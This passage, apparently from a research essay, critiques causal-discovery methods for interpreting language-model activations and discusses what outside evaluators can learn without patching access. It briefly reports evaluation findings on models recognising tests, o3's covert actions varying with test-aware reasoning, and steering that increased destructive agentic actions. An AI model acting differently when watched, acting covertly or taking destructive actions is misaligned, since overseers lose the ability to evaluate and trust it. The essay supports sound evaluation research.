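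The method worked well in simulated tests, which satisfied its assumptions. In a system with three hidden variables and about 51 million samples, it recovered both types of arrows almost exactly. The researchers constrained M so that each variable could affect only those after it in the list. This ruled out loops and matched the true system, although the method still had to put the variables in the right order. In larger simulations with up to 1,024 variables, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. One rival method ran out of memory above 200 variables. These larger tests measured whether the method found the right variables, which is easier than finding the right arrows.

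Song and colleagues then used real text with known patterns. In American court opinions, for example, the word "APPEALS" near the beginning often leads to "AFFIRMED" at the end. They divided the coefficient for the expected pair of features by the standard deviation of all the coefficients, which gave 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails. A regression on the features of an ordinary SAE scored between 0.54 and 0.94.

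This comparison favours a method that sets most coefficients to nearly zero. If 1 per cent of the coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0, their standard deviation is about 0.1, so each non-zero coefficient scores about 10. Song and colleagues' method penalises non-zero coefficients, and they don't mention such a penalty for the ordinary regression. The high scores do show that the penalty didn't reduce the expected pair's coefficient to nearly zero.

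In the main experiment, the model had 3,072 features and delays of up to 20 tokens. They trained it on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, then interpreted the features with the largest coefficients from the text that activated them. Nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" had an arrow to the nouns that follow them, such as "brands", with a coefficient of 0.81. A feature for months had a same-token arrow to one for full dates, with a coefficient of only 0.02.

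The arrows make sense as descriptions of English text, but they can't be direct effects inside the model. All the activations came from one layer. A feature in layer 6 at one token can affect later tokens only through layers 7 and above, so editing it would leave the layer-6 activations at every later token unchanged. The text also came from an existing dataset, so the model's own predictions didn't become part of its input. Arrows between features at the same token can't be direct effects either, because they link features of a single activation vector.

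A hidden common cause would explain the arrows better. Song and colleagues observe that features with strong arrows between them tend to be active on very similar prompts. That would happen if both features depended on the type of document. Once a model has recognised a court opinion, features for "appeals" and "affirmed" can both be active in the right places without either affecting the other.

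The direction of the same-token arrows is doubtful for another reason. In all eight examples that Song and colleagues list, the arrow goes from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one. If the directions were random, all eight would agree only about once in 128 times. The pattern suggests that the fit to real activations also allowed arrows in only one direction in the feature numbering.

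They ran two other checks on real activations, neither of which tested the arrows. On a standard benchmark for SAEs, their features did about as well as those of ordinary SAEs. They also looked at pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and found that the features changed in similar ways across pairs with the same kind of difference, with an average correlation above 0.86. They call this recovering steering vectors, but they didn't use the vectors to steer the model.

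### A fidelity score calculated in the fitted graph

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) report what look like interventions. They recorded activations from layer 12 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. They averaged the activations over each question's tokens, trained an SAE with 256 units and kept the 64 units that were active most often. They then fitted a graph to these units with a method based on DAGMA, which minimises prediction error while ruling out loops. The graphs for the three benchmarks had 226 to 260 arrows.

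The paper defines a Causal Fidelity Score to check its graphs. The score compares the effect of setting a well-connected feature to zero with that of setting a random feature to zero, so 1 means no difference. The graphs scored 5.65 on average, and choosing features at random scored 1.03.

The calculation never uses GPT-2, however. Let C be the table of recorded feature values, with one row per question, and let W be the fitted matrix of arrow weights. The graph's prediction for feature j is column j of CW, which is the sum of every feature's values multiplied by its weight on j. Meherab and colleagues define the effect of feature i as the average change in these predictions, over all the features j that i has an arrow to, when column i of C is set to zero. Only one term in each sum changes, so the effect is

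Δᵢ = (average weight of the arrows from i) × (total recorded value of i)

For example, if a feature has a total recorded value of 300 and two outgoing arrows with weights 0.2 and 0.4, its effect score is the average weight times the total, or 0.3 × 300 = 90. Both factors are known once the graph is fitted, so deleting all of GPT-2's later layers would not change the score.

The comparison with random features has a separate problem. For each pair, the score is the well-connected feature's effect divided by the random feature's effect. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero. To avoid dividing by zero, they set any effect below 0.001 to 0.001, and they cap the ratio at 10. When the random feature has no outgoing arrows, the well-connected feature therefore usually scores 10, whatever the sizes of the other effects in the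 graph.

If half of the features have no outgoing arrows and all the others have equal effects, a well-connected feature scores 10 against half of the random features and 1 against the rest, for an average of 5.5. This is close to the published result, even though a feature with many outgoing arrows in this graph has the same effect as a feature with one.

In the same example, a randomly chosen feature would have arrows half the time, so it would score 2.75 on average against another random feature. The published figure of 1.03 is hard to reconcile with this. The figure is also the same to three decimal places for all three benchmarks. Meherab and colleagues say it is close to 1 "by construction", so it may not come from the same calculation as the other scores.

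Meherab and colleagues argue that the cap makes 5.65 a lower bound on the true advantage. The cap does lower the average, but the ratios it limits come from dividing by an arbitrary small number. Choosing features by their number of outgoing arrows also gives the method an automatic advantage, because the test measures effects along those arrows. One rival method ranks features by their variance and scored 3.38, and the other ranks them by the size of their activations and scored 2.48. Meherab and colleagues label the variance method a version of ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in a language model, but explain that they left out ROME's central step, running the model on corrupted prompts.

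A real test would require ablating the chosen features in GPT-2 and measuring how its answers change. The effects would have to be measured in later layers or at the output, because all 64 features come from the same layer.

### The missing comparison with patching

All five groups worked with networks that they could have edited. They differ in whether an edit would have tested their claims:

| Study | Possible influence between the variables inside the network | What the researchers compared the arrows with |
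|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and colleagues | From feature to object score only | Whether the feature depends on the object's pixels |
| Wang and Boddeti | None | The relation between the resampled labels |
| Chen and colleagues | None | The expected structure of a story |
| Song and colleagues | None directly | Known patterns in text |
| Meherab and colleagues | None directly | The fitted graph itself |

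Whether cars cause wheels and whether a story's background affects its ending are questions about the world, so editing the network wouldn't settle them. Song et al. and Meherab et al. write about processes inside the model, so editing the network is the obvious way to test their claims.

Searches of arXiv found no study that scores an additive noise test against patching or ablation on the same features, although one may have appeared elsewhere. Guo and colleagues came closest by comparing other observational statistics with real edits. Probe coefficients did especially badly at finding the most influential feature. For edits as large as a feature's maximum activation, the feature with the largest coefficient had the largest effect in only 1 of 28 cases, fewer than expected by chance.

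Someone with the weights of a small model could fairly easily run a similar experiment with an additive noise test. It would be useful to measure whether the additive noise model from feature to logit fits better for features that change the logit when edited than for features that don't.

The recordings would need to be larger than those of Guo and colleagues, but a single template with randomly chosen words could supply thousands of comparable prompts. The choice of token position also matters. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the last-token probe missed the predicted effect of ablation for 29 to 37 per cent of the features that FDFI selected, and nearly all of the missed features were always zero at that token. For each of those always-zero features, an additive noise test on the same recordings would have only a column of zeros as input.

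The experiment should also include features that are known to have no effect, such as noisy copies of driving features that the researcher adds to the network and connects to nothing. Finally, the test would need to do better than plain correlation on the same features, since strongly correlated features may be more likely to have an effect.

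## Evidence an outsider can gather when patching is blocked

Causal-direction tests would be most useful to someone who can record a network's activations but not edit them. Few people seem to be in that position in 2026, because whoever controls the activations usually controls the weights too. Outsiders can learn about a feature's effect in other ways, several of which involve real interventions.

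### Who can see activations

Ordinary users of a commercial model see only its outputs, and outside evaluators often get little more. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their paper classifies observing activations as middle-level access and changing them as highest-level access, so read-only access to activations is at least a recognized category.

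In practice, outside evaluators have mostly had access to text. In early 2026 the evaluation organisation METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). The executive summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) doesn't mention activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should get activations by default whenever a model might be recognising tests or hiding its abilities.

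Developers have security reasons to refuse outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a taskforce report that Google supported, lists model theft and the reconstruction of a model's capabilities among the risks.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had much stronger rights since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lists the access the Commission may demand when it evaluates a model, including the weights and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. An evaluator with that access can patch, so it doesn't need a direction test. The Commission's first formal step was more modest, with the AI Office sending requests for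 information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A developer's own monitoring team would have good reason not to edit a model that customers are using, but it can usually rerun the same prompts on a separate copy and edit that. It would have to rely on tests of activations logged from live traffic only if the company had deleted the prompts or no longer had the model.

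Researchers tend to read and edit activations together, as Anthropic did in its work on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic used probes on activations to look for signs that the model recognised a test. The probes found such signs in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned a possible test in only 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant directions, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

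A search of published evaluations and access agreements found no clear case of an outsider who could read a closed frontier model's activations but was forbidden to change them. Private arrangements may exist, but documented ones are very rare, if there are any.

### Random changes to the prompt

Anyone who can choose prompts can run an experiment. Suppose an evaluator writes several hundred requests for advice on storing an object and flips a coin for each one to decide whether the object is a knife or a spoon. Because the coin flip is unrelated to everything else in the request, any systematic difference between the knife and spoon requests in the refusal logit or in a recorded feature is an effect of the word.

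Because a network's computation is almost perfectly repeatable, the evaluator can also run both versions of each request and compare them. A feature that has exactly the same value in both versions, at every token position, can't carry the word's effect to the logit. This could rule out many candidates without assumptions about noise.

The features that remain are harder to separate because changing one word changes many of them. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no method can recover them as separate variables from those texts. New prompts help only if they change one without the other.

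Editing the model's written reasoning is an intervention closer to the output. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment identifies the effect of the written reasoning, but changing a sentence affects many features. Standard black-box access also doesn't allow this kind of edit.

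### Using a prompt change as an instrument

Economists often face a similar problem. They can't set the variable they care about, but something random has shifted it. They call this random influence an instrumental variable and use it to estimate the effect of the variable it shifts.

In a network, the instrument could be a randomly chosen word. Let Z be 0 for "spoon" and 1 for "knife", and let U, also 0 or 1 with equal probability, stand for the rest of the prompt. Suppose that the feature X and the logit L are

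X = Z + U and L = 2X + 3U

The true effect of raising X by one unit is 2. The observer has recorded Z, X and L but not U:

| Word (Z) | Rest of prompt (U) | Feature (X) | Logit (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

An ordinary regression of L on X gives a slope of 3.5, which is too high because U raises both variables. The instrumental-variable estimate uses only the differences that the word causes. Changing the word from "spoon" to "knife" raises the average logit from 2.5 to 4.5 and the average feature from 0.5 to 1.5, so the estimate is

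(4.5 − 2.5) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 2

which is correct, even though the observer never recorded U.

This works only if the word affects the logit through X and by no other route. Now take a second network in which nothing reads X:

X = Z + U and L = 2Z + 5U

The table and the estimate of 2 stay the same, but editing X would have no effect. In general, if the word raises X by a and also raises the logit by c through other routes, the estimate is the true effect plus c/a. This error is especially large when the word barely changes X, because a is then close to zero.

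Changing a word in a transformer's input probably affects the output through more than one feature, because the residual stream and attention heads carry information about each word to many places.

Recording the whole residual stream after some layer, at every position, removes this difficulty, just as it removes hidden common causes. The price is that the observer needs many different word changes. Suppose only two features carry any effect, and the logit responds to them in a straight line with strengths b₁ and b₂. One word change raises both features by 1 and the logit by 2. Another raises the first feature by 2, the second by 1 and the logit by 2. Then

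b₁ + b₂ = 2 and 2b₁ + b₂ = 2

so b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 2. The first feature is an unused copy. If it were an exact copy, though, the observer could only ever learn the sum b₁ + b₂. A real residual stream also has far more than two dimensions, and covering all 11,520 of them for a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small would take at least as many word changes.

Changing several words can at least reveal that an estimate is unreliable. In this example, an analyst who looked only at the first feature would get an estimate of 2 from one word change and 1 from the other. The disagreement shows that at least one of the words also affects the logit by another route, or that the logit doesn't respond linearly to the feature. Agreement is less informative, because similar words may share another route.

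### Concept graphs from rewritten texts

An outsider with no access to activations can still ask how the concepts in a text affect a model's answer. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, a paper from June, automate this for classification tasks. One of their tasks is to decide whether a patient's description indicates migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The method has four steps:

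1. The model classifies each text.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports.
3. The model rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. For example, it might delete the statement that a headache gets worse in the light. The method keeps a rewrite only if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others did.
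4. A causal-discovery algorithm draws a graph of the concepts and the classification.

The third step is the most valuable for an outsider because it actually intervenes on the text. If deleting the remark about light often turns "migraine" into "sinusitis", the remark affects the model's answer. The rewrites also produce combinations of concepts that rarely occur in natural text.

The graph is harder to interpret. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have no true graph to compare it with, so they check how well a concept's direct causes in the graph predict it. For the diagnosis task, the direct causes of the classification predicted it with 63 to 67 per cent accuracy, depending on the model, compared with an average of 56 to 61 per cent for other sets of concepts and 33 per cent for guessing. The improvement over other sets is modest, and their average includes many small sets that would be expected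 to predict poorly. Also, a concept can be a good predictor without being a cause.

The arrows also connect variables from separate runs, because the model labels the concepts in response to one prompt and classifies the text in response to another. An arrow from the recorded label for "sensitivity to light" to the diagnosis therefore can't be a direct effect within the run that produced the diagnosis. The researchers set the algorithm in advance to allow only arrows pointing into the classification, not out of it, so the direction of those arrows isn't a finding. They acknowledge that the method depends on the model to write, label and judge its own examples, and that they haven't verified longer chains in the graph.

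The method can identify which changes to a text alter an answer, within the limits of the model's own labelling, but it doesn't identify an internal feature. An outsider with access to activations could record them for every pair of original and rewritten texts, which would supply a large set of word changes for the calculation with b₁ and b₂.

### What gradients would add

A developer might release gradients but refuse to let anyone edit activations. Releasing gradients is close to allowing all small edits, because, as with intervention attribution, an evaluator who has the gradient for a prompt can calculate the effect of any sufficiently small edit to the activations without making it. An evaluator could also reconstruct the gradient from small edits. In GPT-2 small, one unedited run and 768 runs with tiny edits, one for each entry of the vector at a given position, would be enough to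 reconstruct the gradient at that position.

Gradients would settle the case of the unused copy. If no later computation uses a feature, the gradient along it is zero, even if the feature is perfectly correlated with the logit. For an SAE unit, the gradient has to be taken along the direction that the edit would use. Anthropic used gradients in this way to identify causally important SAE features in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods.

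Large edits are less certain. Gradients usually predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, but they can miss redundancy completely. Let

L = min(1, A + B)

with A and B both equal to 1. The gradient is zero for both features, because a small change to either leaves the total above 1. Removing both lowers the logit from 1 to 0.

The main obstacle to gradient access is probably security. Charnock and colleagues include gradients in the highest level of access and warn that gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model. For example, apart from rescaling, a logit is a weighted sum u·h of the final activations h, so its gradient with respect to h is u, a row of the model's final weight matrix. A developer could release much less by returning only the average gradient along a feature's direction over a set of prompts, which is one number per feature.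 The developer would still need to limit the number of requests, since enough directions would reveal the whole average gradient.

### Testing an open-weight model instead

Anyone can download an open-weight model and patch it. If a feature for dangerous requests drives refusals there, perhaps a similar feature drives refusals in the closed model.

An experiment on an open model can identify a feature's effect in that model. Applying the result to a closed model requires assuming that the closed model has a matching feature and that its later layers use it in the same way. An observer with recordings of both models' activations could test the first assumption by looking for features that respond to the same prompts. Matching recordings wouldn't establish the second assumption, because both models might contain two copies of the same information, and training may have led each to use a different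 copy.

There is little direct evidence on transfer, and it suggests caution. On the diagnosis task, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues found that Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b used similar concepts, which also matched the symptoms that had generated the data, but the graphs connecting those concepts differed between models. On film reviews and on choosing the better of two answers, the concepts themselves differed. These graphs describe labelled texts, not activations, so they are only indirect evidence about features. The ablations by Cho and colleagues address the question more directly, and the effect sizes depended heavily on the layer and on the SAE. A general pattern may therefore transfer better than a claim about one feature.

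Outsiders can also reuse a developer's methods. gentic.news reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated a steering technique from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card. The team built the steering vectors from Anthropic's pairs of contrasting sentences and added many control vectors built from other pairs. These controls are essential because pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will change a model's behaviour.

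Open models are probably most useful for calibration. A researcher could measure how often an observational ranking of features finds real drivers in several open models, then apply the same ranking to recordings from the closed model. This assumes that the ranking works about as well on the closed model, but not that each feature does the same thing there. The assumption is more plausible if the closed model is a fine-tuned version of one of the open models.

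### Patches run on request

The most direct solution is to have someone else do the patching. The outsider specifies the feature's direction, the size of the edit, the layer and token position, the prompts and the output measure. The developer, or a service that hosts the model, runs the edit and returns the average change in the output. If they do this correctly, the outsider gets the evidence needed to test whether the feature drives the output, without access to the weights.

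Parts of this arrangement already exist inside companies. Apollo Research asks that when a developer uses steering to make its model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators get an equivalent "steerable endpoint", a version of the model with the steering built in. That would let evaluators use the developer's chosen edit, though not necessarily one of their own. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a more general system that combines secure hardware with a standard interface. The system would give evaluators information about a model's internal computations but not its raw parameters, and would limit how much information can leave.

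The result of a single request can understate a feature's effect. A backup component can hide the effect of a single ablation, and a direction that the outsider estimated badly from recordings may have little effect when a better estimate would have had a large one. The outsider therefore needs several requests to rule out these explanations for a weak result.

The outsider also has to trust whoever runs the patch. A simple check is to request an edit with a known answer. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing the first prompt's residual stream after some layer with the second's, at every position, must produce the second prompt's logits. The outsider can compare these with the model's ordinary output on the second prompt. This would catch a faulty implementation, but a dishonest developer could pass the check and falsify other results.

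*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check, with less work, a developer's claims about how often a model meets a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a certain patch lowers the refusal logit by at least one unit. To detect an error of size g, the developer runs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only about 1/g. For g = 0.01, that means roughly 10,000 evaluations by the developer and 100 by the auditor, ignoring constant factors. But the auditor's own evaluations have to be trustworthy. For a claim about patches, the auditor would need to run the patched model on some prompts, perhaps on secure hardware or at the developer's offices.

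### Choosing which patches to request

A developer that runs patches for outsiders will probably limit how many they can request, both to save staff time and to prevent them from reconstructing the weights. This makes it important to choose the features well. If an outsider has recordings of 2,000 features, 50 of which are real drivers, and can request only 40 patches, choosing at random would find one driver on average.

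A direction test could help rank the candidates. The analyst would score how well an additive noise model fits from each feature to the logit, skipping the reverse direction because the order of computation rules it out. Among the features that fit well, the analyst would first patch those with the steepest regression curves. An exact but unused copy of a driving feature would also rank high, but patching it once would show that it has no effect on the logit. An unreliable ranking could therefore still be useful if it finds more drivers than a ranking that takes less compute.

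Nobody has shown that the direction test finds drivers better than ranking features by plain correlation, the obvious alternative because it takes almost no compute. An outsider could use 20 patches on the direction test's top candidates and 20 on correlation's, and see which list contains more drivers. Methods that look for influential directions from the start may be better than either. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) searches without labels for directions in activation space that must change for a model to behave differently, assuming that only a few concepts need to change at once. The method recovered the right factors in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, and the paper also applied it to refusals. An outsider would still need patching to confirm the directions it finds.

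Patching features in groups could reduce the need to rank them. Suppose one of 64 features drives the output. The outsider asks the developer to ablate all 64 together, then 32 of them, then half of whichever group contains the driver, and so on. Seven patches are enough to find it. The search can fail if the effects of several features cancel or if a backup component takes over, and ablating dozens of features at once may push the network into a very unusual state. Still, it would be hard to match this method with a statistical ranking when the group is small and one feature dominates.

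On a narrow set of prompts, a direction test may be more useful as a warning about individual estimates. A residual that depends on the feature is a reason to patch the feature, if the answer matters, rather than drop it or rely on the regression curve. A large gap between the regression slope and an instrumental-variable estimate, such as the 3.5 and 2 in the example with the two words, is a similar warning that doesn't depend on the shape of the noise.

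Recordings can also be useful after an intervention. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of tests on an Anthropic model, describes how steering towards positive emotions such as calm made destructive actions more common. Higher activations for positive emotions also preceded such actions in transcripts without steering. Steering showed that the directions can change the model's behaviour, and the recordings showed a matching pattern in the unedited model. An outsider who gets only a few patches could also use recordings to check whether an effect found by patching is likely to matter in ordinary use.
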